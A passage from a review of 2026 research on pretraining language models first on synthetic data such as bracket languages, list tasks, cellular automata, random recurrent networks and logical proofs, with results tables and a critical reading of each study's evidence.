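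They tested four languages. 1-Dyck and k-Shuffle Dyck meet both conditions. k-Dyck is hierarchical, but C-RASP can't define it. The copy language, written ww, consists of a string followed by an exact repetition, such as `1 2 3 1 2 3`. It is context-sensitive, but its links all cross instead of nesting, and C-RASP can't define it either.

The languages were otherwise as similar as possible. All three bracket languages had the same distribution of nesting depths, and all except 1-Dyck used 128 different tokens (64 bracket types). The model was Pythia 160M, the smaller of two they used from a family built for research. After the synthetic phase, they trained it on C4, a collection of cleaned web text, for 10,000 steps (roughly 665 million tokens).

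| First phase | In C-RASP? | Loss on C4 | BLiMP | Retrieval loss | Text steps replaced per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 3.780 | 71.0% | 3.393 | – |
| 1-Dyck | yes | 3.760 | 71.7% | 3.373 | 3.0 |
| k-Dyck | no | 3.743 | 71.9% | 3.338 | 3.6 |
| k-Shuffle Dyck | yes | 3.741 | 71.8% | 3.297 | 7.2 |
| Copy language | no | 3.792 | 71.4% | 3.341 | −0.3 |
| English (C4) | – | 3.754 | 71.0% | 3.354 | 6.7 |
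| Random binary strings | – | 3.810 | 71.2% | 3.416 | −6.6 |
| Random integers | – | 3.798 | 71.2% | 3.409 | −6.0 |

Pretraining on random strings made the model worse, so an arbitrary warm-up doesn't help. All three bracket languages lowered the loss. The improvement from k-Shuffle Dyck was about 1%, but the loss fell on 99.8% of the validation documents.

### How far the results support each condition

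The evidence that hierarchy matters is fairly good. The copy language raised the loss at every length of synthetic phase Hu and colleagues tried. But it is a poor test of hierarchy alone, because it is neither hierarchical nor in C-RASP, and the study had no language that is in C-RASP but not hierarchical. The copy language also improved retrieval about as much as k-Dyck did, so the model did learn something useful from it.

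Hu and colleagues also tested whether the benefit comes only from the local statistics of the brackets, such as which bracket tends to follow which. They generated imitations of k-Shuffle Dyck that preserved the frequencies of single tokens, pairs or triples but not the rule that every bracket must close. All of these helped less than the real language, so local statistics do not explain all of the benefit. They may explain part of it, since the imitation that preserved triples did best of the three.

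Support for the C-RASP condition is much weaker. It rests on the comparison between k-Shuffle Dyck and k-Dyck, whose losses differ by 0.002, well within the reported margin of about 0.015 on each. k-Shuffle Dyck was clearly better only on verbatim retrieval. 1-Dyck meets both conditions but did worse than k-Dyck, which meets only one, though having just two tokens may also have hurt it. The first version of the paper presented the results as supporting the whole hypothesis, but the published abstract claims only "modest support" for the second half.

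k-Shuffle Dyck seems twice as efficient as k-Dyck in the last column of the table, but this reflects only the length of the synthetic phase. For each bracket language, Hu and colleagues tried four durations between 500 and 4,000 steps and kept the best. The effect of duration was U-shaped: the later loss on English first fell and then rose again as they added more synthetic steps. The best duration was 500 steps for k-Shuffle Dyck and 1,000 for k-Dyck. Multiplying by the rates in the table gives about 3,570 replaced text steps in both cases. k-Shuffle Dyck produced the same saving in half the time, which is a real but modest advantage.

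The most puzzling result is the English control, in which a first phase of 500 steps on C4 replaced about 3,300 steps of training on the same corpus. Much of that saving probably comes from the learning-rate schedule, which restarts in the second phase with weights that already encode something about sequences. This seems to help whether the model learned it from English or from brackets. The English first phase improved loss by two thirds as much as k-Shuffle Dyck did. Each bracket language also used the best of four durations, while the English control was fixed at 500 steps. Brackets still gave a lower loss than English, but by 0.013, a much smaller effect than the comparison with no first phase suggests.

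BLiMP scores rose with all four formal languages and didn't change with English, which Hu and colleagues take as a sign that formal languages alter how models generalise. The increases were below one percentage point, and the margin over the model with no first phase was 1.1 points. The results on individual phenomena don't fit a simple explanation based on grammar either. k-Shuffle Dyck raised accuracy most, from 51.7% to 58.3%, on words like "ever" that require a suitable context such as "only". Accuracy fell from 70.5% to 68.9% on filler-gap sentences, where a question word belongs to an empty place later in the sentence, even though these are among the BLiMP phenomena most similar to a pair of distant brackets.

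### The run with a billion parameters

Hu and colleagues then trained Pythia-1B, a model with about a billion weights, for 25,000 steps on 1.63 billion tokens of C4. When they first trained it for 500 steps on k-Shuffle Dyck, it reached the baseline's final loss after 1.10 billion tokens in total, which is the source of the often-quoted 33% saving in tokens. About 30 million bracket tokens replaced roughly 17 times as many tokens of text. The model trained first on brackets also did better than the English control on loss, BLiMP and retrieval.

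The number comes from a single run, as Riazhskykh and colleagues point out, and later attempts to repeat it have had mixed results. They also note that the model saw only 1.6 tokens of text per weight, while the usual recommendation is 20 or more. A head start matters most when training stops early, so the experiment can't show whether the saving would last through a run of normal length.

Hu and colleagues probably did not find the best settings. Their main experiments used 64 bracket types, but in the smaller model 128 gave better results than 32, 64 or 256 on every measure. Testing each setting takes a lot of compute because it involves training a language model on text afterwards.

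### Sentence structure without words

k-Shuffle Dyck has little in common with human grammar beyond having long-distance links. Its brackets may cross anywhere, whereas in a sentence the links depend on the position of each phrase in a fixed structure. Mita, Someya and colleagues (2026), in *Language Acquisition Device in Large Language Models*, tested whether a more language-like generator would work better. Their title refers to Chomsky's proposal that children are born with constraints that exclude most conceivable grammars.

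Their generator, MP-STRUCT, borrows three operations from the Minimalist Program, Chomsky's later theory of grammar. It builds a clause as follows:

1. Merge combines two pieces into a larger one. It joins a determiner and a noun, as in "the dogs", then a verb and its object, as in "chase a cat", and then the subject and this verb phrase.
2. Agree copies the subject's number, singular or plural, to the position that carries tense. In English this decides between "chase" and "chases".
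3. Move copies the subject to a place further left and leaves a marker called a trace where it was. In some clauses it also moves a phrase to the front, as in "which cat did the dogs chase", with a trace after "chase".
4. Finally, the program writes the resulting tree out from left to right and deletes all the words.

The output is a string of brackets, category labels, number features and traces, like a linguist's tree diagram without the words. A model can learn from it only which labels occur together and how they are arranged, not any vocabulary.

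Mita and colleagues trained Pythia-1B for 500 steps on synthetic data and 25,000 steps on C4, as in Hu's largest experiment, but with sequences half as long. They ran every condition with three random seeds. They also tested MP-STRUCT Core, a simplified variant that replaces the linguistic labels with abstract tokens.

| First phase | Reduction in total steps | BLiMP |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 75.8% |
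| Random tokens | no saving | 76.1% |
| 1-Dyck | no saving | 75.9% |
| k-Shuffle Dyck | 29% (± 7) | 76.4% |
| MP-STRUCT | 29% (± 6) | 75.5% |
| MP-STRUCT Core | 31% (± 6) | 76.4% |

In MP-STRUCT's best run, the model matched the baseline's final loss after 500 synthetic steps and 15,755 text steps, 35% fewer steps in total than the baseline. Removing any one of the three operations from the generator made the final loss worse. But the full generator did no better than k-Shuffle Dyck, so the added linguistic detail did not improve efficiency. It did not improve grammar either. On BLiMP, the model first trained on sentence structure scored slightly lower than the baseline, which had no first phase, and lower than the model first trained on random tokens. k-Shuffle Dyck and Core beat the baseline by a statistically significant 0.6 points.

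The study has no natural-language control. In Hu's smaller experiment, training on English first gave most of the reduction in steps, so it is unclear how much of the 29% or 31% depends on the synthetic data.

### Reversed, shuffled and meaningless English

Models pretrained on MP-STRUCT differed from those pretrained on k-Shuffle Dyck in what they then learned easily. Following earlier work on "impossible" languages, Mita and colleagues trained models on three distorted versions of English that violate rules found in all human languages. They subtracted the loss on normal English from the loss on each distorted version. A large positive difference means the model learns normal English much more easily.

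In the first version, they shuffled the tokens within each 21-token window according to a fixed pattern. This was harder than English for every model, regardless of its first training phase. In the second, a grammatical marker appeared exactly four words after its verb. Every model reached a lower loss on this than on English, perhaps because the markers are extra tokens that a model can easily predict by counting. Neither version showed a difference between the synthetic languages used in the first phase.

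The third version was English written backwards. Models pretrained on k-Shuffle Dyck learned reversed and normal English about equally well, while those pretrained on MP-STRUCT had clearly more difficulty with the reversed version. Mita and colleagues interpret this as a human-like bias, since people process sentences in one direction.

A difference in symmetry between the generators explains much of this result. If one reverses a k-Shuffle Dyck string and swaps opening and closing brackets, the result is another valid k-Shuffle Dyck string, so training on the language shouldn't make a model favour either direction. In MP-STRUCT, by contrast, phrases always move left and their traces stay on the right. The experiment shows that a directional property of the synthetic data can survive 25,000 steps of training on text. It doesn't show that the model acquired anything specific to human language,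 because many other left-to-right patterns might have the same effect.

In a further test, Mita and colleagues removed the meaning from C4 but kept its grammar. They replaced its nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs with random words of the same grammatical form, as in Lewis Carroll's poem *Jabberwocky*, and trained new models on the result. Every model had a higher loss on this text than on normal English, but the increase was smaller after pretraining on MP-STRUCT than on k-Shuffle Dyck. This suggests the MP-STRUCT models relied somewhat more on sentence structure and less on which words tend to occur together.

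### Core and the C-RASP condition

MP-STRUCT Core has one kind of bracket for the structure of the clause and four for the links within it: singular agreement, plural agreement, movement, and the selection of a noun by its determiner. It also has three head tokens that mark the main layers of the clause. Mita and colleagues compared it with a control that interleaves the same five kinds of bracket at random. They illustrate the two as follows, with numbers for the kinds of bracket:

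- Random interleaving: `[0 (1 (2 (4 ]0 )4 )1 [0 )2 ]0`
- Core (first six tokens): `[0 H_C (1 [0 H_T (2`, with a head token directly before each round bracket

Core led to a lower loss on C4 than random interleaving. Mita and colleagues argue that Core is also outside C-RASP, because a head token such as `H_C` must stand directly before its bracket, and checking this requires a condition on two positions at once. If they are right, a language that does not satisfy the second half of the expressivity hypothesis performed at least as well as k-Shuffle Dyck, which does. 1-Dyck satisfies both halves but brought no saving. Mita and colleagues conclude that being definable in C-RASP is neither necessary nor sufficient for a useful first phase.

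The conclusion is plausible, but Core's lead of two percentage points is well within the variation between seeds. The argument about C-RASP is less rigorous than Hu's proof for k-Dyck. In that proof's exchange between Alice and Bob, Alice could tell Bob in one short message whether her last token was a head token, so the same proof doesn't show that Core is outside C-RASP. Even if C-RASP can't express the rule, the rule is much easier to check than unlimited nesting with several bracket types. Hu and colleagues also described C-RASP languages only as generally equal or better, without claiming that all others must fail.

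Core may be a bigger problem for the first half of the hypothesis. According to the published algorithm, each clause has exactly one layer of each kind and contains no other clause, so only finitely many clauses are possible. The program writes one clause after another until the sequence is full, which makes the language regular, the lowest level of the Chomsky hierarchy. It has nested brackets, but a machine with a modest number of states could recognise it. A short, repetitive pattern with a few levels of nesting apparently works as well as a language that requires unlimited memory to recognise.

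Mita and colleagues offer a different explanation, which they call dependency identification ambiguity. In a randomly interleaved string, several earlier brackets of the same type may still be open when a closing bracket appears, and nothing indicates which one it matches. In Core, head tokens mark the location of each link, so an attention head has fewer places to search. On this view, a good synthetic language trains a model to find one specific earlier token and makes that token easy to find.

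One difficulty with this idea is that ambiguity about partners doesn't worsen the best possible prediction in k-Shuffle Dyck, since any open type may close next. Landmarks could still help the network develop attention heads that look up earlier positions, but the study didn't examine the heads. Mita and colleagues also acknowledge that they have no general measure of ambiguity. They add that landmarks enlarge the vocabulary and may make the strings more predictable, and either effect could explain the gain.

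The ranking of the two languages did not hold in a larger model. Yamaguchi and colleagues found that in a 3-billion-parameter model, k-Shuffle Dyck raised average scores on ten standard tests by 1.3 points and Core raised them by 0.9. They attribute both gains to better retrieval over long distances, not better grammar.

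## Experiments with algorithms, cellular automata and logical derivations

Researchers first used bracket languages as models of grammar, but much of the benefit of training on them seems to come from practice at finding earlier tokens. Data can provide this practice without resembling a language. In 2026 several groups tried generating data from list-processing algorithms, cellular automata, random untrained networks and logical proofs. Two of the groups also trained on about 100 billion tokens of text, far more than earlier studies used.

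### List algorithms in very small models

Jiang and colleagues took most of their generators from earlier work, including the one for the Set task. In each task below, the generator draws a random input and the model must write the tokens after the arrow. Only those tokens count towards the loss.

| Task | What the model must write | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | A copy | `1 2 3 → 1 2 3` |
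| Reverse | The list backwards | `1 2 3 → 3 2 1` |
| Sort | The list in ascending order | `3 1 2 → 1 2 3` |
| Set | The list without repeats | `1 2 2 → 1 2` |
| Union | Two lists merged without repeats | `1 2, 2 3 → 1 2 3` |
| Delete | The list without one given number | `1 2 3, 2 → 1 3` |
| Stack | The final contents of a stack, top first | `1 2 3 P → 2 1` |

In the Stack example, `P` removes the top number, 3. The program mostly adds numbers in the first two thirds of the input and mostly removes them in the last third.

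Jiang and colleagues also used k-Dyck, k-Shuffle Dyck and an elementary cellular automaton, which is a row of cells that are each 0 or 1. All cells update at once, and each new value depends on the cell and its two neighbours. Under Rule 110, which can in principle carry out any computation, a cell becomes 0 if all three values are 1, or if the cell and its right-hand neighbour are both 0. Otherwise it becomes 1. If cells beyond the edges count as 0, the row `0 0 0 1 0` turns into `0 0 1 1 0`, then `0 1 1 1 0`, then `1 1 0 1 0`. The model is given one row and must predict the next.

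To find out what models learn from each source, Jiang and colleagues trained two-layer transformers first on procedural data and then on simple tests. In the recall test, the model reads 30 pairs of a marker and a value, then one of the markers again, and must give the matching value. One addition test uses five-digit numbers in the normal order, and the other uses ten-digit numbers in reverse order, so that the model writes the digits in the order in which carries arise. The sorting test uses ten numbers. The table gives the average accuracy over ten seeds.

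| First phase | Recall | Addition | Reversed addition | Sorting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11% | 59% | 76% | 83% |
| 4-Dyck | 98% | 53% | 36% | 56% |
| 16-Dyck | 97% | 88% | 84% | 96% |
| 8-Shuffle Dyck | 10% | 68% | 90% | 84% |
| Set | 19% | 53% | 45% | 94% |
| Union | 10% | 49% | 51% | 17% |
| Rule 110 | 11% | 70% | 91% | 77% |
| Best source for each test, shuffled | 10% | 52% | 65% | 70% |

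Pretraining on nested brackets (k-Dyck) raised recall from 11% to 98%. Crossing brackets gave no reliable gain, although they had worked better for English in Hu's experiments. A likely reason is that the answer in the recall test depends on one particular earlier token, as does the next closing bracket in k-Dyck but not in crossing sequences.

For the last row, Jiang and colleagues shuffled the tokens within each training sequence. This preserved how often each token occurred but destroyed the order, and it removed the gain on all four tests. The gain therefore depends on token order, and a warm-up on the same symbols isn't enough.

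The first phase can also do serious harm. The 4-Dyck data improved recall but lowered accuracy on reversed addition from 76% to 36%. With 16 bracket types instead of four, the same generator improved all four scores, with a large gain on reversed addition. Some differences are uncertain. On reversed addition, the baseline's standard deviation between seeds was 23 points, more than the 15 points that Rule 110 added.

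### From lists to text, code and mathematics

Jiang and colleagues then tried the sources on models with 124 million weights, using small collections of Wikipedia articles and Java code. Set, Sort and Union worked best, so they kept those three. This choice did not follow from the two-layer tests, in which Union had done nothing for recall and had cut sorting accuracy to 17%. They dropped k-Dyck, which had been the best source for recall. The two-layer tests show that procedural data can teach specific skills, but not that these skills are what helps with text.

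The main experiments used C4, a corpus of commented code called CodeParrot, and a set of mathematics questions generated by a program. Jiang and colleagues measured how much of this data a model first trained on procedural data needed to match a baseline trained on all of it.

| Later training data | Weights | Procedural tokens | Share of the data needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| C4 | 124 million | 2.1 million | 55% |
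| CodeParrot | 124 million | 2.1 million | 67% |
| Mathematics | about 124 million | 10.4 million | 86% |
| C4 | 1.3 billion | 82 million | 66% |
| CodeParrot | 1.3 billion | 82 million | 75% |

In the first row, 2.1 million procedural tokens replaced about 295 million tokens of text, or roughly 140 text tokens per procedural token. In Hu's largest experiment, the rate was about 17.

The synthetic phase was longer than its token count suggests. Sequences had at most 128 tokens and each batch contained 64 sequences, so 2.1 million tokens correspond to between 250 and 2,000 weight updates, compared with 10,000 in the whole C4 run. The phase still took little computation, but that many updates could have moved the weights into a better range.

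The baseline may also have been weak. Jiang and colleagues started the text phase at the full learning rate, with no warm-up, which is riskier for random weights than for weights that have already been trained. They tried four sequence lengths and many durations for the synthetic phase but took the text-phase settings from earlier work. They also had no control with a first phase on ordinary text, which might have given part of the same saving.

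In the model with 1.3 billion weights, pretraining on Union lowered perplexity from 28.8 to 27.3 on C4 and from 3.45 to 3.36 on code. BLiMP accuracy rose from 73.2% to 75.5%, a larger gain than Hu and colleagues got from brackets in their smaller model. The larger model was trained on about five tokens of C4 per weight, well below the usual recommendation of 20. Gains on later tests were small but consistent. Accuracy on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, rose from 37.3% to 38.2%. A small code model solved a few short programming problems, while its baseline solved none in 80 attempts at each.

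More procedural data did not always help. Set and Union transferred best to C4 when the model had learned the task only moderately well, but transfer from Sort kept improving as the model got better at the task. Vocabularies of 25 or 50 symbols worked worse than 100. Jiang and colleagues also mixed Set with Union, marking each sequence with a token for its task, and several mixtures gave lower perplexity than either task alone.

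### A new rule for every sequence

A model that trains on Sort applies the same rule in every sequence. Lee and colleagues chose NCAs because they can make the model work out a new rule each time. Their automaton is a grid of 12 by 12 cells whose edges wrap around, and each cell is in one of ten states. The program builds a sequence as follows:

1. It draws random weights for a small neural network and a random starting grid.
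2. For each cell, the network takes the 3 × 3 block of states around it and gives a probability for each possible new state. The program draws one, nearly always the most likely.
3. All cells change at once, and the program repeats the update with the same network, so one rule governs the whole sequence.
4. The program cuts each grid into 36 patches of 2 × 2 cells and turns each patch into a number from 0 to 9,999. A patch with the states 3, 0, 7 and 1 becomes 3 + 0 × 10 + 7 × 100 + 1 × 1,000 = 1,703.

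Each grid takes up 38 tokens, including a marker at each end, so a sequence of 2,048 tokens contains about 53 successive grids. The first grid is random, but the model can predict later ones if it infers the rule from the early changes and applies it. An ordinary processor generates the whole data set in minutes.

Lee and colleagues trained models on 164 million NCA tokens and then on web text, mathematical web pages or code. The table gives the final perplexity of models with 1.6 billion weights. The last two rows are natural-language controls of equal length, one of which uses FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages.

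| First phase | Web text | Mathematics | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.66 | 8.11 | 1.92 |
| NCA | 13.82 | 7.70 | 1.84 |
| Brackets of 128 types | 14.36 | 7.91 | 1.85 |
| C4 | 14.69 | 8.14 | 1.89 |
| FineWeb-Edu | 14.66 | 8.16 | 1.89 |

The NCA phase lowered perplexity by 4 to 6%. On web text, the difference was many times larger than the variation between seeds, which was 0.02 or less for these two models. On code, training on brackets lowered perplexity almost as much, perhaps because programs also contain many brackets.

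On web text, the benefit fell from 8.6% for models with 400 million weights to 5.8% for those with 3 billion, but on FineWeb-Edu it grew from 4% at 1.6 billion weights to 6% at 3 billion. The larger FineWeb-Edu model reached the baseline's final perplexity with 1.6 times fewer tokens. Its run is the most informative because it used 98 billion tokens of text, about 33 per weight, while the models in the table were trained on between 2.5 and 8 tokens per weight.

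Lee and colleagues also tuned the learning rate and weight decay separately for each method, including the baseline. A badly tuned baseline is therefore less likely to explain their results than those in Jiang's study.

Their natural-language controls are harder to interpret, because a first phase on text brought no gain on web text or mathematics. In the main comparison, every model received new embeddings after the first phase, which discards more of what a model learned from text than of what it learned from automata. Lee and colleagues therefore ran another control that kept its embeddings and trained on 1.6 billion tokens of FineWeb-Edu, ten times the NCA budget. The NCA model still finished with 5% lower perplexity, though restarting the learning-rate schedule put this control at a disadvantage.

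Results on reasoning tests were mixed. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the NCA model found a correct answer within 32 attempts for 37.9% of the problems, compared with 36.6% for the baseline. On BigBench-Lite, a collection of varied reasoning tasks, it scored 36.5% with four attempts, compared with 25.9% for the baseline, but 15.0% with one attempt, compared with 15.4%. Training on the automata may have made the model's answers to these tasks more varied but individually no more reliable.

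### Compressibility as a setting

Some random rules freeze the grid after a few steps, while others keep it changing chaotically. Lee and colleagues sort the rules by how well gzip compresses their output. Gzip is a compression program that replaces repeated stretches with references to earlier ones and gives frequent symbols shorter codes. A 4,000-byte sequence that gzip shrinks to 1,200 bytes has a ratio of 30%. For the main experiments, the generator discarded every sequence with a ratio of 50% or less and drew a new rule.

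They then compared four ranges of this ratio. Sequences above 50% worked best for models later trained on web text, and sequences between 30% and 40% worked best for models later trained on code. Code is also more compressible than web text. With gzip, code shrinks to 32% of its original size, while web text and mathematics shrink to between 60% and 70%. Lee and colleagues report that mathematics also benefits from the more complex automata, and they propose matching the complexity of the synthetic data to that of the target data.

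This is the clearest example so far of a generator setting that predictably affects later training. An experimenter could instead filter web text by its gzip ratio, but that would also change the topic and style. In an automaton, the alphabet, the grid and the form of the rule stay the same.

The evidence for the matching principle is limited. The comparison of ranges covers one text corpus and one code corpus, and some of these experiments used only two seeds. With four ranges compared, the best-performing one could match the corpus by chance.

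It is also unclear what the ratio measures. Lee and colleagues use it as an upper bound on Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a sequence. But every sequence comes from a network of the same small size, so nearly all of them can be produced by a short program, however chaotic they look. gzip can't find this program because it detects only repeats. The ratio is therefore closer to a measure of how hard the rule is to spot, and it doesn't distinguish a rule that is hard to spot from no rule. Pure noise would score highest, although random strings made Hu's models worse.

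The experiment also varied the number of cell states. More states make the sequences harder to compress, but pretraining on two-state automata gained the most from additional NCA data. With 10 or 15 states, the benefit peaked at an intermediate amount of data. The number of states also changes the vocabulary size. A patch of 2 × 2 cells has 16 possible values with 2 states, 10,000 with 10 and 50,625 with 15, so the experiment can't separate the effect of rule complexity from that of vocabulary size.

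### Random networks and noisy text

Web text contains repeated menus, lists of bank codes and other noise that filters miss. In *Synthetic Pre-Pre-Training Improves Language Model Robustness to Noisy Pre-Training Data*, Guo, Peng and colleagues (2026) tested whether training on synthetic data before pretraining makes a model less sensitive to this noise. Like Lee and colleagues, they generated sequences with random networks, in their case a fixed set of 1,000 recurrent networks.

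A recurrent network carries a memory from one token to the next, here a list h of 64 numbers. It updates the memory by

h_t = A e_{t−1} + W h_{t−1},

where e_{t−1} selects the column of A that belongs to the previous token. The network then converts h_t into a probability for each of 50,304 tokens, and the program draws the next one. If the program draws token 17, for example, column 17 of A enters the memory and makes certain tokens more likely for a while. In another network, token 17 has a different column and different successors. Guo and colleagues scaled W so that the slowest-fading part of the memory loses about a tenth of its strength per step, which leaves about a third after ten steps.

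The published weight scales give the entries of A a typical size of 1/√50,304, or about 0.004. With values this small, the probabilities of the possible next tokens would differ by only about 1%, and the sequences would be almost pure noise. But the sequences worked clearly better than pure noise in the experiments, so the program that generated them may have used larger values than the description implies.

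Guo and colleagues trained models with 160 million weights on this data for 500 steps, then for 10,000 steps on a version of C4 in which they had replaced a share of the sequences with random tokens. The table shows the final loss on clean text, averaged over three seeds.

| Share of noise | No first phase | k-Shuffle Dyck | C4 | Random networks | Gain from random networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
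| 0% | 3.627 | 3.619 | 3.613 | 3.603 | 0.024 |
| 10% | 3.659 | 3.645 | 3.635 | 3.628 | 0.031 |
| 30% | 3.719 | 3.703 | 3.703 | 3.681 | 0.038 |
| 50% | 3.818 | 3.798 | 3.786 | 3.761 | 0.057 |

The gain more than doubled between clean data and 50% noise. But more noise also meant less real text, since a model trained on half noise saw only half as much of C4. Guo and colleagues also ran the experiment for 20,000 steps. At 50% noise, this longer run contains as much real text as the clean run of 10,000 steps, and the gain was 0.031, compared with 0.024 in the clean run. Most of the apparent resistance to noise may therefore be the familiar advantage of a head start when text is scarce.

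A test on naturally noisy data gives better evidence. Guo and colleagues used another language model to score web pages by how predictable they were, then trained on either the most or the least predictable third, about 660 million tokens in each case. The synthetic phase helped in both cases, but it helped more on the less predictable pages.

Pretraining a billion-weight model on 65 million synthetic tokens before text lowered its final loss by 0.10 to 0.15 at noise levels up to 15%. The model needed up to 49% fewer text tokens to reach the baseline's loss, while a C4 control of the same length gave only a marginal gain. Like Hu's largest run, this one stopped at about 1.6 tokens of text per weight, so the same doubt about longer training applies.

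Generating the data with one or ten networks gave little benefit, and the full effect needed about a hundred or more. Using networks with a much larger memory, of 512 or 1,024 numbers, removed most of the gain. A varied set of rules seems to help as long as the model can learn each of them, which fits Lee's choice of a new automaton for every sequence. Guo and colleagues also generated imitations that kept only the frequencies of single tokens, pairs or triples. These gave gains of at most 0.014, compared with 0.026 to 0.052 for the original sequences.

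### Logical derivations

In *Logic Before Language*, Cheng, Aletras and Valentino (2026) argue that brackets and list operations are too simple to prepare a model for language. A reader of a sentence has to track who did what, which pronoun refers to whom, and what words like "every" and "some" apply to. Formal proofs require similar tracking. Cheng and colleagues collected 247 inference rules: 49 from propositional logic, which deals with "and", "or" and "if"; 77 from term logic, which deals with statements like "all A are B"; and 121 from first-order logic, which adds variables and quantifiers.

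The generator works backwards from the conclusion, a method called backward chaining:

1. It picks a goal, such as `Q or P`.
2. It looks for a rule whose conclusion has this form. One such rule derives `Q or P` from `if G then Q`, `if F then P` and `G or F`, so these three formulas replace the goal.
3. It expands one of the new formulas in the same way. For example, `G or F` follows from `H` and `if H then (G or F)`.
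4. It stops after at most ten expansions. The formulas that remain are the premises, and reading the tree in the other direction gives the proof: first `G or F`, then `Q or P`.

Each step of the proof becomes one exercise. The model receives the premises, the steps so far and the goal, and must write the next step character by character. The program also makes five variants of each proof with different letters, so the model can't rely on particular symbols.

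Many of the proofs are more roundabout than this example. In one published sample, the same formula appears as the first, third and fifth steps because the program applied a rule, reversed it and applied it again. Often several next steps are valid, but only the one the program happened to use counts as correct. The model therefore gets a lot of practice at copying and rearranging formulas, much like the substitution exercises in *LIME*, and may learn less about proof than one would expect from the data.

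Cheng and colleagues trained a model with 254 million weights on 2.6 billion tokens of proofs and then on about 109 billion tokens of FineWeb-Edu. The second phase used more than 400 tokens of text per weight, so the experiment tests whether the benefit of training on proofs first lasts through very long training on text. They first trained two other models for a similar length on earlier kinds of procedural data.

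| First phase | Perplexity | Accuracy on 17 elemental tasks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.18 | 77.3% |
| Set, Sort and Union | 11.09 | 76.8% |
| k-Dyck and k-Shuffle Dyck | 11.07 | 80.3% |
| Logical derivations | 11.07 | 87.4% |

After so much text, the gain in perplexity was only about 1%, or 0.4% of the loss, and pretraining on proofs did no better than pretraining on brackets. BLiMP scores levelled off at around 80% for all four models within the first 25 billion tokens. The evidence in favour of logic therefore comes from the elemental tasks, which test simple skills such as forming a plural, changing a letter to upper case or finding who received the apples in a short story.

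Cheng and colleagues chose these 17 tasks from a suite of 130, keeping a task if at least one model with a synthetic first phase reached 80% accuracy on it. This rule favours those models, because it excludes any task that only the baseline mastered. An appendix describes the selection differently, as the tasks without a clear point at which the skill emerged. It also plots the results for each of the 130 tasks.

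Several of the tasks are also very small. One has a single question and two others have six each. If all tasks count equally, the answer to that single question moves the average by almost six points, while the logic model's lead over brackets is seven points. Each model also comes from only one training run.

Cheng and colleagues report that the logic model reached an average of 80% with 36 billion fewer text tokens than the baseline. The baseline finished at 77.3%, so it must have reached 80% earlier and then fallen back. The average evidently moves by several points during training, so the exact saving is hard to trust.

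The comparison with other procedural data was uneven. Proof sequences ran up to 2,048 tokens, while the bracket and list sequences stopped at 128, so only the logic model was trained to find information far back in its input. The other two models were probably also trained on their synthetic data for too long. The bracket phase had 2.6 billion tokens, about 80 times the amount of k-Shuffle Dyck that worked best for Hu and colleagues. The experiment shows that a small gain in perplexity can last through 100 billion tokens of text, but it doesn't establish that logic is the best kind of procedural data.

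### Procedural data for vision

A vision transformer cuts a picture into square patches and treats them much as a language model treats tokens. Lee and colleagues got the idea for their patches from this method. In *Can You Learn to See Without Images?* (2026), Shinnick, Jiang and others gave vision transformers a procedural warm-up before training them on pictures. Jiang and colleagues report that the warm-up improved visual learning, and they take this as a sign that procedural data can teach mechanisms that are useful for any kind of input.

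Earlier work on vision had used synthetic pictures instead. In a 2024 experiment cited by Jiang and colleagues, Nakamura and others pretrained vision transformers on altered copies of a single fractal image. After fine-tuning, these models matched ones pretrained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. One explanation, which Lee and colleagues attribute to Baradad and others, is that useful synthetic pictures share statistical properties with natural scenes, such as similar patterns at different scales. This can't easily explain a benefit from data that contains no pictures. The transformer pretrained on such data more likely learned something about relating one part of its input to another, as the language models seem to have done.

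## Replications, larger models and equal-compute tests

Most of the gains described so far come from groups testing their own generators, often with a single training run per setting. Between August and October 2026, three studies tested existing generators more rigorously. Riazhskykh and colleagues repeated the bracket experiments in six languages with three random seeds, and found that the effect often changed sign between seeds. Yamaguchi and colleagues trained models with up to 7 billion weights, and found that the benefit persisted. Stern and colleagues held total computation fixed, so that any spent on the synthetic phase was unavailable for training on text, and found no benefit.

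### Six languages and three seeds

Riazhskykh and colleagues trained models on Albanian, Czech, Danish, Dutch, English and Finnish. The models had 154, 308 or 481 million weights outside the embedding table, and each size used either the Llama 3 or the Gemma 3 tokenizer. The first training phase used k-Dyck or k-Shuffle Dyck with 64 or 128 bracket types. Training every combination with three seeds gave 432 models to compare with baselines.

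They score each model by its saving in tokens, as Hu and colleagues did. If a model never reaches the baseline's final loss, they instead measure how early the baseline reached that model's final loss and report the result as a negative number.

The smallest models gave the clearest results. There were 24 combinations of natural language and bracket language for each tokenizer:

| Tokenizer | Gain with all three seeds | Mixed | Loss with all three seeds |
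|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 15 | 8 | 1 |
| Gemma 3 | 5 | 14 | 5 |

English did best, with consistent gains in seven of its eight combinations. With the Llama tokenizer, nested brackets of 128 types helped in every language with every seed. They saved 18% to 24% of the tokens in English, but only 0.9% in one Czech run.

The results were much less stable in larger models, even in English. The table shows the token savings for English in the largest model with the Gemma tokenizer.

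| First phase | Seed 1 | Seed 2 | Seed 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64-Dyck | +16% | −17% | −22% |
| 128-Dyck | +18% | −19% | +21% |
| 64-Shuffle Dyck | +17% | −22% | −21% |
| 128-Shuffle Dyck | +16% | −22% | −19% |

A single run would have looked like a successful replication with the first seed and a clear failure with the second. Whether the effect is positive or negative depends more on the seed than on the brackets. All four comparisons for each seed apparently use the same baseline, so an unusually good or bad baseline would produce this pattern. Much of the instability may therefore come from the baselines, which had no bracket pretraining. Measuring the effect in token savings also magnifies small differences in loss.

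The Gemma tokenizer splits bracket numbers into digits, so the model has to match strings of digits instead of single symbols. This may explain why its gains were smaller. But the tokenizer also splits natural text differently and changes the size of the embedding table, so the experiment can't isolate the cause.

With the Llama tokenizer, k-Dyck usually saved more tokens than k-Shuffle Dyck. Hu and colleagues had found the opposite ranking, which was their main evidence that a useful formal language should be definable in C-RASP.

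Riazhskykh and colleagues also expected crossing brackets to help most in languages whose sentences contain many crossing links, but they found no stable correlation. They tested more than 20 linguistic properties, and only the smallest models with the Gemma tokenizer showed correlations that held across seeds, such as larger gains for languages with longer sentences and smaller gains for those with richer word endings. With six languages and so many properties, a few such correlations could easily arise by chance.

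Like Hu's largest run, the study trained its models on too little text for their size, between 0.7 and 2.6 tokens per weight. Each training step also used only 32 sequences, which makes the weight updates noisy.

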